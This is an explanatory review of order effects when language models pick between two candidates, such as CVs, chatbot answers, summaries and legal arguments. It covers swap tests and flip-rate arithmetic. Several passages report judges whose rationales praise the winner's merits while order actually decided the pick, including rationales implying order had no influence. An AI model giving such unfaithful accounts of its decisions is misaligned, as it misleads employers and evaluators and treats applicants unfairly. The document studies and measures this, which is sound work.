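# Order effects when language models choose between two candidates, and the merits they cite

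## How swapping the order tests a choice and the reasons given for it

People often ask large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which of two things is better. Recruiters have begun using them to compare job applicants, and developers use them to compare answers that other models wrote. Researchers call this task pairwise comparison and call a model that compares or grades candidates an LLM judge. The judge picks one candidate and, if asked, explains its choice in a few sentences. The choice can depend on which candidate the model read first, but the explanation tends to discuss the candidates rather than their order.

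In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives a model two CVs for a ward manager job. Reid has run wards for twelve years, while Novak has run one for four years and has a master's degree in nursing management. With Reid's CV first, the model picks Reid and writes that her long experience makes her the stronger applicant. A clerk then puts Novak's CV first, changes nothing else, and asks again in a fresh conversation. The model now picks Novak and writes that his formal training sets him apart. Both explanations describe the chosen candidate accurately, and a hospital director who read only one of them would notice nothing odd.

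A candidate's slot is its place in the prompt, first or second. Position bias is a tendency to pick a candidate because of its slot. It is called primacy when it favors the first slot and recency when it favors the last. In a swap test, the model sees the same pair twice, with only the slots exchanged. A pair flips when the model picks a different candidate in each order. In an early example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 preferred an answer by GPT-3.5 when it came first, describing it as more detailed, but preferred the rival answer when the order was swapped.

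A model's rationale is the text it writes to justify its pick, and the cited merits are the strengths of the winner that it names there. A rationale is faithful if it reports what led to the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and points out that an explanation can have either property without the other. Both of the hospital's rationales are plausible, but it is much harder to find out whether they are faithful.

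### Why the exchange isolates a cause

The clerk's two requests contain the same applicants, job and instructions, and differ only in which applicant comes first. If the model reliably picks Reid in one order and Novak in the other, the order must be causing the difference, and order has no bearing on who would be the better ward manager. The test is unusually easy to run because it doesn't require knowing which applicant is stronger. "Reid is stronger" and "Novak is stronger" can't both be right, so at least one of the model's answers must be wrong.

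Swapping tests the effect of order only if nothing but the candidates' positions changes. The main experiment in Rozado (2026), *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, swapped the names on two CVs, which tests the effect of the names rather than the positions. A follow-up analysis found that most of the 22 models favoured whichever candidate came first. If the prompt always calls the first answer "Assistant A", swapping the answers also swaps their labels. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, went from favouring the first answer in 75.0% of pairs to favouring it in 11.2%, so much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the label.

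Labels also complicate the analysis. A judge that consistently prefers Reid should answer "A" in one order and "B" in the other, as *LLMAdBench* (2026) explains. If it answers "A" both times, it has chosen a different candidate each time. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) therefore translates every label back into a candidate before any analysis. It also lists conditions for interpreting the effect of a swap as causal: the service behind the model must stay stable between calls, and one call must not affect another.

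### Counting flips

In this invented example, the clerk runs 100 pairs of applicants in both orders and allows no ties. The 200 verdicts are as follows.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first slot | Verdicts for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same applicant wins both times | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| First slot wins both times | 33 | 66 | 0 |
| Second slot wins both times | 7 | 0 | 14 |
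| Total | 100 | 126 | 74 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs that flip, (33 + 7) / 100 = 40%. The first-pick rate is the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot, 126 / 200 = 63%. The net slot effect is the first slot's lead over the second, 63% − 37% = 26%, or 2 × 0.63 − 1. It can also be calculated as (33 − 7) / 100 = 26%, because a pair with a steady winner gives each slot one verdict and cancels out. A negative value would mean recency.

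Published papers report the net slot effect in different ways. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses a "position score", which is the net slot effect with ties counted as zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports position bias as the distance of the first-pick rate from 50%, which is half the absolute value of the net slot effect. The example would score 13 points on that scale.

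If the 33 and the 7 were 20 and 20 instead, the first-pick rate would drop to exactly 50% and the net slot effect to zero. The judge would look unbiased on those two numbers, but it would still flip on 40 pairs in 100. The net effect is the difference between the two kinds of flip, so they can cancel out. One of the judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B, had a position score of −0.01 although only 68.1% of its verdicts survived the swap. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found models that lean towards the first résumé when both are strong and towards the second when both are weak. Pooling strong and weak pairs would hide much of that.

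Totals for each candidate can mislead too. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that a judge which always takes the first text gives every candidate a score of 0.5, which looks like perfect indifference. Position bias can also be present when the same model wins overall in both orders, since a strong model could win 90% of comparisons from one slot and 60% from the other. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Ayyagari found the same overall winner in both orders of a small swap pilot and concluded that position bias was ruled out for that pair of models. Ayyagari concedes, though, that the quality gap between the two models might mask a slot effect on closer pairs.

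Most real users see a verdict from only one order. A first-pick rate of 63% in a single order might mean that the better applicants happened to come first. In the example, where both orders are known, 66 of the 126 verdicts for the first slot (52%) come from pairs where swapping the order changes the chosen candidate, compared with 14 of the 74 verdicts for the second slot (19%). A pick that goes against the judge's lean is therefore much more likely to survive a swap than one that goes with it, though the rationales for both may read exactly the same.

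### Order or chance

A pair's verdict can also flip by chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature zero, which ought to remove the randomness, Ayyagari found that identical requests produced conflicting verdicts in 0.13% to 9.7% of comparisons, depending on the judge. If Reid wins one run and Novak the next, someone can't yet attribute the change to the order. They would first have to run the same order more than once to see how often the judge's verdict changes anyway.

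Suppose the model picks Reid with probability a when her CV is first and b when it is second, and that runs are independent. Averaged over the two orders, two runs in the same order (repeated runs) disagree with probability a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). Two runs in opposite orders (swapped runs) disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). The difference is (a − b)², which is zero if order has no effect, so any extra disagreement between swapped runs is due to order. For example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, repeated runs disagree 33% of the time and swapped runs 58%, a gap of 25 percentage points, which equals 0.5².

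In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), repeating 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, while swapping the candidates' order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Chance can therefore explain only a small part of those changes, but it matters more for some other judges. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller comparison that also varied the wording of the instructions. Run-to-run variation accounted for 76.3% of all disagreement for a Qwen model and 88.5% for GPT-OSS, whereas order was the largest estimated source for Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

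A judge that always picks the first slot would be perfectly consistent across repeated runs, so consistency doesn't rule out position bias. Norman and colleagues found close to this combination in Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest repeat reliability of the judges they tested (0.992) and also the largest position bias, with a first-pick rate 19 points from even. Some papers, including Ayyagari's and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), use "flip rate" for disagreement between identical runs. Here, a flip means that the winner changes when the candidates swap slots.

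Sometimes the flip rate alone can rule out chance. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple judges. One has a preference but is unsteady, picking its favourite with probability p whatever the order. A pair flips when the two runs disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability peaks at 50%, when p = ½, so unsteadiness alone can't push the expected flip rate above 50%.

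The other judge ignores the CVs altogether and picks the first slot with probability q. The applicants have traded places between the runs, so picking the same slot twice means picking two different people. The judge picks the first slot twice with probability q² and the second slot twice with probability (1 − q)², and its flip rate is therefore

q² + (1 − q)² = ½ + ½(2q − 1)².

If a judge ignores the candidates and picks the first slot with probability q, swapping the order should flip its choice on at least 50% of pairs, and on 100% if it always picks the first slot. A flip rate clearly above 50%, over enough pairs to make chance an unlikely explanation, therefore points to slot-following rather than noise. Gemma, one of the model families in the study by Awuni and colleagues, flipped on 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected from a judge that follows only the slot with q at about 0.88.

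A flip rate below 50% is ambiguous, and the invented judge's is 40%. A judge that ignored content and picked the first slot 63% of the time, as this one does, would flip on about 53% of pairs, so the content of the CVs probably affects this judge's choices. If the flips came only from unsteadiness, they would split about evenly, with 20 favouring each slot, but 33 favour the first slot and 7 the second. Forty tosses of a fair coin split that unevenly only about once in 24,000 tries. The judge seems both to respond to the CVs and to lean towards the first slot.

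When order certainly caused a flip, the model may have had no preference and let position break the tie, which does little harm, or it may have had a real preference that position overrode. Yin and colleagues call the latter a fragile preference and illustrate it with made-up scores. Candidate a scores 5, candidate b scores 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. With no randomness, whichever candidate is first wins, just as if the two were tied. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first candidate's score, a wins 62.5% of the time when it is first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it is first. Many runs in both orders at a higher temperature can therefore reveal a preference for b that two runs at temperature zero would not show.

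### What a flip shows about the reasons

A pick that changes when the order is swapped does not by itself show that the reasons given for it were made up. That inference conflates three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that order changed the pick is about the model's behaviour, so swapped runs and repeated runs are enough to establish it, and there is no need to read the rationale.

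Reading a rationale shows whether it omits order, but the omission counts against the rationale only if order affected the choice. The swap test therefore has to come first, to identify the decisions that order helped settle.

A swap test can't show that the cited merits are untrue or that they didn't matter. Reid's CV shows whether she has twelve years' experience. To test whether those years mattered, one could delete them, leave her in the same slot and see whether the model still picks her. If it does, her experience was not needed for that pick, even if the model cited it as a reason.

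Even when order tipped a decision, the merits cited for it can be true and can have mattered. In the made-up scores above, candidate a wins from the first slot with 5.2 points, 5 of which don't depend on the slot. Suppose those 5 points reflect her merits. If she had only half of them, she would lose from either slot. A rationale that lists her strengths therefore covers most of what went into her score. But it can't explain why she beat b, because she had the same strengths when she lost in the other order. "Reid is stronger because of her experience" is a comparison, and the model reversed it although every fact about Reid and Novak stayed the same. The rationale is at least incomplete as an explanation of why the model chose Reid over Novak. Tests of the merits themselves are needed to show whether it is worse than incomplete.

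A coherent rationale does little to show that a judge chose on the merits. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people only the rationales, without the answers, and asked which answer each one favoured. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers could still identify the verdict from 87% of the rationales. Those rationales usually matched the verdicts, as they would if a judge picked by position and looked for merits afterwards.

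Choosing the same applicant in both orders doesn't show that the model's stated reasons were its actual ones. In the 60 pairs where this happened, the model might have chosen based on CV length but praised the applicant's experience.

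## Experiments in which models choose between two job applicants

The hospital and its clerk are invented, but researchers have run similar tests on real models. Rozado ran the largest of these hiring experiments. A group of 13 language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. Each of the 22 models under test read every job description with two randomly drawn CVs from that occupation, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and was asked to choose the better-qualified applicant. Rozado presented each pair twice, in separate conversations, and exchanged the names the second time. He discarded the 0.4% of answers that gave no usable choice and kept 30,690 decisions.

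In Rozado's tests, the models chose the first-listed applicant 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models favoured the first applicant by a statistically significant margin, and one, Google's gemini-2.0-flash-thinking, favoured the second. Position mattered more than gender, since the models chose women 56.9% of the time. It also mattered more than labels, since the models chose "Candidate A" only 52.3% of the time when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". An earlier study by Puutio and Lin (2025), which Rozado cites, also found that ChatGPT favoured the first résumé it processed.

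### Did the CVs move, or only the names?

Rozado's wording leaves it unclear what changed places between the two presentations, and so whether this was a swap test. Rozado describes the model in the main experiment reading the same two CVs again with the names swapped, which would mean that the CVs stayed in the same order and only the names at the top changed. But in describing the "Candidate A" experiment, Rozado writes that the candidates' positions were swapped, "as in Experiment 1".

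The two statements agree if "candidates" means the names or labels, because swapping those between two fixed CVs reverses their order. A related study makes this reading more likely. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, describes nearly the same procedure and says explicitly that the first document stayed first while its gender label changed. Still, the wording of the CV study doesn't settle which reading is correct.

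If the CVs kept the same positions both times, a model that chose the first applicant twice also chose the same CV twice, and that pair can't show whether it chose based on the CV or the position. The study then has no flip rate, but its first-pick rate is still usable. Rozado drew the CVs at random, so over hundreds of pairs the better CV should have been first about half the time.

Chance differences in how often the better CV came first can't explain the order effect either. In the worst case, where all 22 models saw the same 700 pairs and agreed on the better CV in every one, the share of pairs with the better CV first would typically differ from 50% by about 1.9 percentage points, the square root of 0.25/700. The observed rate is 13.5 points from 50%.

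The first-pick rate of 63.5% also gives a minimum for the missing flip rate. The share of pairs in which a model picks whichever CV comes first exceeds the share in which it picks whichever comes second by 2 × 0.635 − 1 = 27 percentage points. The flip rate is the sum of these two shares, so it can't be smaller than their difference. If Rozado had shown every pair of CVs in both orders, the winner would probably have changed in at least 27% of pairs, averaged over the models, and perhaps in many more.

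The models explained their choices at length, but Rozado extracted only the winner's name from each response, using another model, gpt-4o-mini. The study therefore doesn't measure which merits the explanations cited or whether any mentioned the candidates' order. In a blog post about the same results, *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) writes that the models produce "articulate responses" without principled reasoning behind them. This is an impression, though it may well be true.

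### Being chosen for something bad

In a companion study that covers more than hiring, Rozado had 20 models choose between two people in 24 kinds of decision. Half of the decisions had a good outcome for the person chosen, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and half had a bad one, such as a layoff or an eviction. The models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time when the outcome was good, but order had much less effect or none when it was bad.

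On its own, neither of two simple explanations for favoring the first-listed person predicts an order effect near zero when the outcome is bad. If a model tended to name the first person it read about, it would be as likely to lay off the first-listed employee as to promote her. It would tend to lay off the second employee if it rated the first more highly. The two tendencies could be cancelling out, or the documents in the bad-outcome cases could have differed more, so that order had less influence.

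A model that picks the first applicant out of habit and then praises her is making up its reasons afterwards. But if listing her first led the model to rate her more highly, its reasons reflect its actual assessment, which the order has biased. The picks alone can't show which of these happened.

### Strong pairs and weak pairs

Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write résumés for four occupations at four levels of quality, labelled Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak. GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3 8B then compared résumés from the same level in both orders. Each résumé appeared under several names, so each model made 768 comparisons between applicants of the same gender at each temperature.

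All three models leaned towards the first résumé in strong pairs and the second in weak ones. Llama 3 8B favoured the first résumé at the top two levels, while the other two models did so only at the very top level.

These effect sizes need careful interpretation because the researchers picked résumés for which order was likely to matter. For each level, they kept three résumés that each won in at least one of the six orders in which a model could read them. With these résumés, GPT-4o-mini chose the one in its favoured slot in 93.6% of same-gender comparisons at temperature zero. This shows how strong the effect can get when applicants are closely matched, but not how often they are that closely matched.

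To separate real preferences from ties, Yin and colleagues compare what a model does at temperature zero with what it does at temperature one. Let P₀(a) be the share of picks that go to candidate a at temperature zero, with equally many runs in each order, and let P₁(a) be the same share at temperature one. Their definitions are then:

- The model has a robust preference for a if P₀(a) is about 1 and P₁(a) is above 0.5.
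- It has a fragile preference for a if P₀(a) is about 0.5 and P₁(a) is above 0.5.
- It is indifferent if P₀(a) is about 0.5 and P₁(a) is exactly 0.5.

With the made-up scores from before, whichever candidate is listed first wins when there is no noise, so P₀(b) is 0.5. With noise, b wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second, an average of 62.5%, which makes the preference for b fragile.

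In tests with real models, one applicant in a pair of résumés won 1.5 times as often as the other over both orders, a split of about 60 to 40. More of the evidence comes from a side experiment about paint colours for a child's room, which avoids the complications of names and careers. At temperature zero, every model picked the same slot at least 98% of the time at every level of quality. At temperature one, eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level showed a statistically significant preference for one of the two colours, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The models therefore had a preference in many of the apparent ties, and in one of the two orders they picked their less preferred option.

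"Inferior" here means only that the model chooses that applicant less often over many runs, and that applicant might be the better engineer. The method also assumes that being first helps both candidates equally. If a gained more from being first than b did, a would win more often overall and the framework would record this as a preference for a. This could happen, because Yin and colleagues found that the effect of being first changes with quality, but two applicants from the same quality level are probably similar enough to keep the distortion small.

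The experiment also compared the effects of order and gender by pairing men with women. In these mixed pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the applicant in its favoured slot 92.8% of the time, only slightly less often than in same-gender pairs. The rate fell from 87.6% in same-gender pairs to 84.3% in mixed pairs for Claude 3 Haiku, and from 89.2% to 72.3% for Llama 3 8B. Nearly all the applicants chosen from the less favoured slot in mixed pairs were women.

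Particular names also affected the choice. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, though both names came from a list of common names for white Americans and the researchers varied the résumés and the order. So an applicant could win in both orders because of their name, just as they could because of the length of their CV.

All three models were small, dated from 2024 and are now several generations old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The results show that order can override a real preference, but this needed testing on newer models and with a better standard for which applicant should win.

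### Applicants of known strength

For *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market and had GPT-5.6 write a résumé for each that met only the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones, leaving the rest of the résumé unchanged. For a software engineer, a weaker version might omit the work with databases, and a stronger one might add experience with Docker, a tool for packaging software.

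This produced 210 résumés whose relative strength doesn't depend on any model's preferences, though it depends a little on the researchers' own. When people with expertise in the fields compared original and edited résumés, 79.6% of their 186 judgments matched the ranking the researchers intended. The edits were highlighted for them, so the disagreements probably reflect different views about what a job needs rather than missed details.

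MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B compared pairs of résumés in both orders and could declare a tie. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

The size of the gap is unclear. Roy and colleagues report it as "58% more" for Nemotron and "45% more" for DeepSeek, but don't specify whether they mean percentage points. If the stronger résumé won 40% of the time from the first slot, for example, 58 percentage points more would be 98%, while 58 per cent more would be about 63%. Both readings fit the statement that the stronger résumé won less than half the time from the first slot.

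They also infer that the weaker résumé was more likely to win when it came second. That doesn't follow, because ties were possible. A model that picks the stronger résumé 40% of the time could declare a tie 35% of the time and pick the weaker résumé only 25% of the time. The direction of the bias is much more certain, because putting the better applicant first lowered her chance of winning, and it was clear which applicant was better.

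Nemotron and DeepSeek could usually tell these résumés apart when they scored them one at a time, out of 100. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average score they gave in all 14 jobs, and removing one lowered it in 11. But order still affected their choices when they saw two résumés together. This resembles a fragile preference, except that the preferred applicant had more of the qualifications the job required.

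Roy and colleagues examine written justifications in a separate experiment on attempts to override the hiring rules, but they don't report what the models wrote when order affected the pick. A rationale for choosing the weaker applicant would be interesting, since a reader could check it against a known gap in her qualifications.

### Rankings of four

Position had a much smaller effect, in the opposite direction, in another recent audit. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank four applications at a time for jobs, loans or urgent medical care. The audit mainly tested for racial and gender bias, so each ranking included four levels of quality, and each racial group appeared equally often at each level and in each position.

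First-listed applications gained 0.11 of a rank (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one of every nine rankings. The effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same rankings.

Vohra and Ravikiran estimate that the effect of position exceeded the largest of twelve demographic effects by 0.045, but the interval runs from −0.167 to 0.057, so the data don't establish that position mattered more. The interval extends so far below zero partly because repeatedly resampling the data tends to inflate whichever demographic estimate comes out largest. In the experiments by Rozado and by Yin and colleagues, order more clearly had a larger effect than gender.

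The result is only indirect evidence about choices between two applicants, because it pools hiring with lending and medical triage and because the models could give equal ranks. They did so every time the applications differed only in a name or a minor detail. The models gave only numbers, so there are no rationales to compare with the rankings.

### Why the direction changes

The table sets the designs side by side.

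| Study | Models | Task | Difference between applicants | Slot favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, CVs | 22 | Pick one of two | Random CVs from one occupation | First, in 21 models |
| Rozado, 24 scenarios | 20 | Pick one of two | Different documents for one scenario | First for good outcomes; little or no effect for bad ones |
| Yin and colleagues | 3 | Pick one of two | Same level of quality | First for strong pairs, second for weak ones |
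| Roy and colleagues | 4 | Pick one of two, or tie | Up to three qualifications added or removed | Second, in all 4 models |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | Rank four, ties allowed | Four levels of quality | First, slightly |

The direction of the order effect can depend on the model. In the CV study, gemini-2.0-flash-thinking favoured the second slot, while the other 21 models favoured the first on the same task. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are also reasoning models and all favoured the first slot.

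The slot a model favours can also change with the applicants, as the results for strong and weak résumés show. GPT-4o-mini was one of the 21 models that favoured the first slot in Rozado's experiment, but in Yin and colleagues' experiment it did so only for the best résumés. This difference makes sense if Rozado's CVs looked strong, and they probably did, since they averaged above 8.6 out of 10 when rated one at a time, according to Rozado's preprint.

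Applicant quality might also help explain why Roy and colleagues found the opposite preference. Their basic résumés only just met the requirements and many of the others fell short, so a model might treat them as it treats weak applicants. Some evidence counts against this. When their models ranked four résumés in all 24 possible orders, the strongest did best in last place, and this held for résumés with added qualifications as well as for those with qualifications removed. But the quality level at which the preference reverses differs between models, and for these four models it could be higher than that of any résumé in the set. Alternatively, these models might favour later applicants at every quality level.

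Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model compares each applicant with a baseline from its training. It would give too much credit to applicants above the baseline, which would help the first one, and too little to those below it. They concede that this explanation doesn't readily extend to choices among three applicants. With three résumés, GPT-4o-mini preferred the middle one at three of the four levels, so its order effect isn't just a preference for the first or last résumé.

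The small effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings is easier to explain. When four applications differ clearly in quality, a slight advantage from position will rarely change their order. If the preference for a position also varies with quality, combining applications of different quality will cancel some of it. The answer format could also matter, since Rozado's models wrote long responses and Vohra and Ravikiran's returned only numbers.

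None of the five studies varied the model, the quality of the applicants and the form of the answer together, so these explanations remain guesses. A good first test would be to give Roy and colleagues' models applicants at the four quality levels.

Because the direction of the order effect varies, someone reading a single rationale can't tell from the winner's position alone whether the order helped her. In the four models that Roy and colleagues tested, being listed first was a disadvantage, so a rule of distrusting the reasons given for first-listed winners and trusting the rest would be backwards.

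### From invented applicants to real ones

Every résumé in these hiring tests was synthetic. This matters little for the claim that order can change which candidate a model picks, since swapping the order tests that equally well with synthetic or real résumés. Using synthetic résumés also let Roy and colleagues remove one qualification and leave everything else unchanged, which would be difficult with real ones.

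These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often order decides real cases. A model with no randomness that adds a fixed bonus to the first applicant's score would change its choice when the order is reversed only if the gap between the two applicants is smaller than the bonus. Its flip rate is therefore the share of pairs with such a small gap, and researchers who deliberately select similar applicants raise that share. A company whose applicants vary widely could see far fewer flips from the same model.

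It is unclear how closely matched Rozado's applicants were. When the models rated each CV alone, CVs under women's names averaged 8.65 and CVs under men's names averaged 8.61. Rozado takes this as a sign that the models weren't responding to clear differences in skill. But each CV appeared under both a man's name and a woman's, so the two averages cover the same CVs and would be about equal even if half of them were excellent and half were poor.

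Rozado makes a better case for the experiment's relevance by pointing out that employers often narrow the field to a few finalists with similar qualifications. Order could matter a good deal at that stage if an employer lets a model compare them. By then, however, the employer will usually also have interviews and references, which none of these experiments included. Order ought to matter less in early screening, where applicants differ more. That isn't safe to assume, though, because the models Roy and colleagues tested still responded to order when one applicant had qualifications that the other lacked.

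Real résumés also have odd layouts, gaps and unclear job titles. These could give a model stronger reasons to prefer one candidate, or make the comparison harder and increase the effect of order. The experiments don't follow decisions through to a hire. A recruiter might overrule the model, or might read its confident paragraph about the winner and not examine the candidates further. Roy and colleagues note that they didn't study how recruiters use the assessments or whether the assessments predict anything about employment.

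An employer could fill part of this gap by running pairs of its past applicants' records through the model in both orders, repeating some runs to measure chance variation. This would show how often, among its own applicants, the model's choice changes when the order is reversed.

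## Experiments in which models judge answers, arguments and texts

Most swap tests have been about texts rather than job applicants. Researchers noticed the problem in 2023, when they began using GPT-4 and similar models to grade chatbots' answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice to produce pairs of similar quality. GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap in only 65% of the pairs. *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, published the same year by Wang, Li and colleagues, used a different set of 80 questions, the Vicuna benchmark. With ChatGPT as the judge, changing the order alone could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of them.

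Zheng and colleagues used the MT-Bench questions, which come with a prompt for the judge. Under this prompt, the judge must give a short explanation and then a verdict, and must make sure that "the order in which the responses were presented does not influence your decision". A rationale written under that instruction implies that order did not influence the verdict. If swapping the answers reliably reverses the verdict, that implication is false for the rationales given in both orders. GPT-4 had this instruction when swapping the answers changed its verdict on 35% of pairs.

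### Chatbot answers

Awuni and colleagues had four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) write answers to 194 prompts and then judge them. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

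The judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, a net slot effect of about 56%. The flip rate can't be much smaller than the net effect, and here the two are almost equal, so nearly all the flips must have favoured the first slot. Ties, about 3% of verdicts, make this calculation slightly inexact. Judges that ignored the answers and picked the first slot 77.8% of the time would have flipped on at least 65% of pairs and picked the second slot both times on at least 5%. The answers therefore affected the verdicts, while the order effect fairly consistently favoured the first slot.

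Gemma's flip rate fits the judge described earlier that follows only the slot and picks the first answer 88% of the time. Awuni and colleagues infer that a single verdict from Gemma contains little stable information about the answers. But a judge with no randomness would flip just as often if it added a bonus to the first answer's score large enough to decide 78.8% of pairs. In the other 21.2%, the same answer would win in either order. Across both orders, this judge would pick the first answer 89.4% of the time (78.8% plus half of 21.2%), which is hard to tell from 88%.

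The difference affects whether the reasons a judge gives could explain its picks. Any merits that the slot-following judge cited would have nothing to do with its picks, whereas the other judge weighs the answers every time but usually gives order more weight. Repeating each request in the same order would distinguish the two, because the slot-following judge would contradict itself on 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of pairs and the other never would.

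### Summaries and images

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three models compare machine-written summaries of news articles. The models answered with one letter, A, B or C (for a tie), so there are no rationales to examine. To separate order from preference, the method gives each pair a number θ for how strongly a judge prefers summary a to summary b, and gives each judge a number β for its pull towards the first slot. The log-odds of choosing a over b are then

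- 2(θ + β) when a comes first
- 2(θ − β) when a comes second.

Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β. For an evenly matched pair, θ is zero, so the odds of choosing the candidate in the first slot are e^(2β). A negative β therefore means a recency effect, in which the second slot is favored.

| Judge | Pairs where the first slot won twice | Pairs where the second slot won twice | β | Chance of choosing the first slot in an even pair, ties aside |
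|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues counted 908 order-sensitive cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, including the 795 in the table and 113 that followed some less regular pattern. The main experiments used 1,000 pairs. If each of the three judges saw all of them, the flip rates are about 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 30% for GPT-4o-mini and 11% for DeepSeek.

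Among pairs that flipped, the second slot won 99.9% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 91% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates look similar, but one of the two models flipped more than twice as often as the other. DeepSeek's overall result is close to neutral because it rarely flipped. When it did, the second slot won 68 times to 38. A fair coin tossed 106 times would give a split at least that uneven only about once in 200 tries, so DeepSeek probably leans slightly toward the second slot too.

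The second summary always appeared under the heading "Assistant B", so some of Claude Haiku 4.5's lean could be a preference for the letter rather than the position, as was partly the case for Claude-v1 in 2023.

Few of these studies repeated identical requests to measure how much of the flipping was due to chance. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) did so for judges that compare edited images. One judge, Qwen3.5, reversed its verdict on 60.9% of swapped pairs and 10.5% of repeats. As explained earlier, the gap between those rates is the average of (a − b)², where a and b are a candidate's chances of winning from the first and second slots. Ignoring ties, the 50.4-point gap means that changing slots typically moved an image's chance of winning by about 71 percentage points.

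### Legal arguments

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether a model acting as a court would decide a case differently if the parties changed places. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so each side had a serious case. Language models wrote the arguments, and 20 model set-ups decided who should win.

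In the order test, GPT-5.1 argued for one party and GPT-4o for the other. GPT-5.1 was usually much more persuasive, which should have made order matter less than in a closer contest. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments still changed the winner in 11.2% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 57.8% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. The other set-ups fell in between.

Chance explains more of this than the paper acknowledges. As a control, Suttle and Lillis gave each model the facts of a case without any arguments and recorded how often it returned its usual answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro with its larger reasoning budget did so 92% of the time. A flip compares two runs, and either one can depart from the usual answer, so two runs would disagree by chance up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 14.7% of the time. The flip rate of 11.2% is below that figure, though above the 8% of single runs that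 departed from the usual answer.

By that reckoning, chance could account for every flip in five of the 20 set-ups. But one of the five, Magistral Small, picked the second party 59.5% of the time, a significant lean, so order probably affected it too. Chance can't account for every flip by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget, which flipped on 18.1% of trials when chance would produce at most about 6%. The control is imperfect because a model may answer more or less consistently once it has arguments to read, and running the same prompts twice would have given a better baseline.

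The models wrote out their reasoning and then named the winner on the last line. Suttle and Lillis noticed that the named winner occasionally contradicted the reasoning, though they don't give a count. In those trials, the written reasons don't explain the verdict.

### Close contests

A small order effect shouldn't change the verdict when one answer is much better. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Judging the Judges*, using 15 judges and more than 150,000 comparisons. The quality gap between the two answers strongly affected position bias, while prompt length had only a weak effect.

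Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using a test suite called SAGE. In a first check on 1,120 pairs of answers, swapping the two answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These rates are a little higher than flip rates as defined here, because they also include pairs with a winner in one order and a tie in the other.

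The main experiment used 650 questions and two sets of answers. For the easy set, six models of very different ability each answered every question. For the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they were much closer in quality. Inconsistency rose from 7.2% on the easy set to 25.0% on the hard one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 14.3% to 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat, and from 22.1% to 57.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

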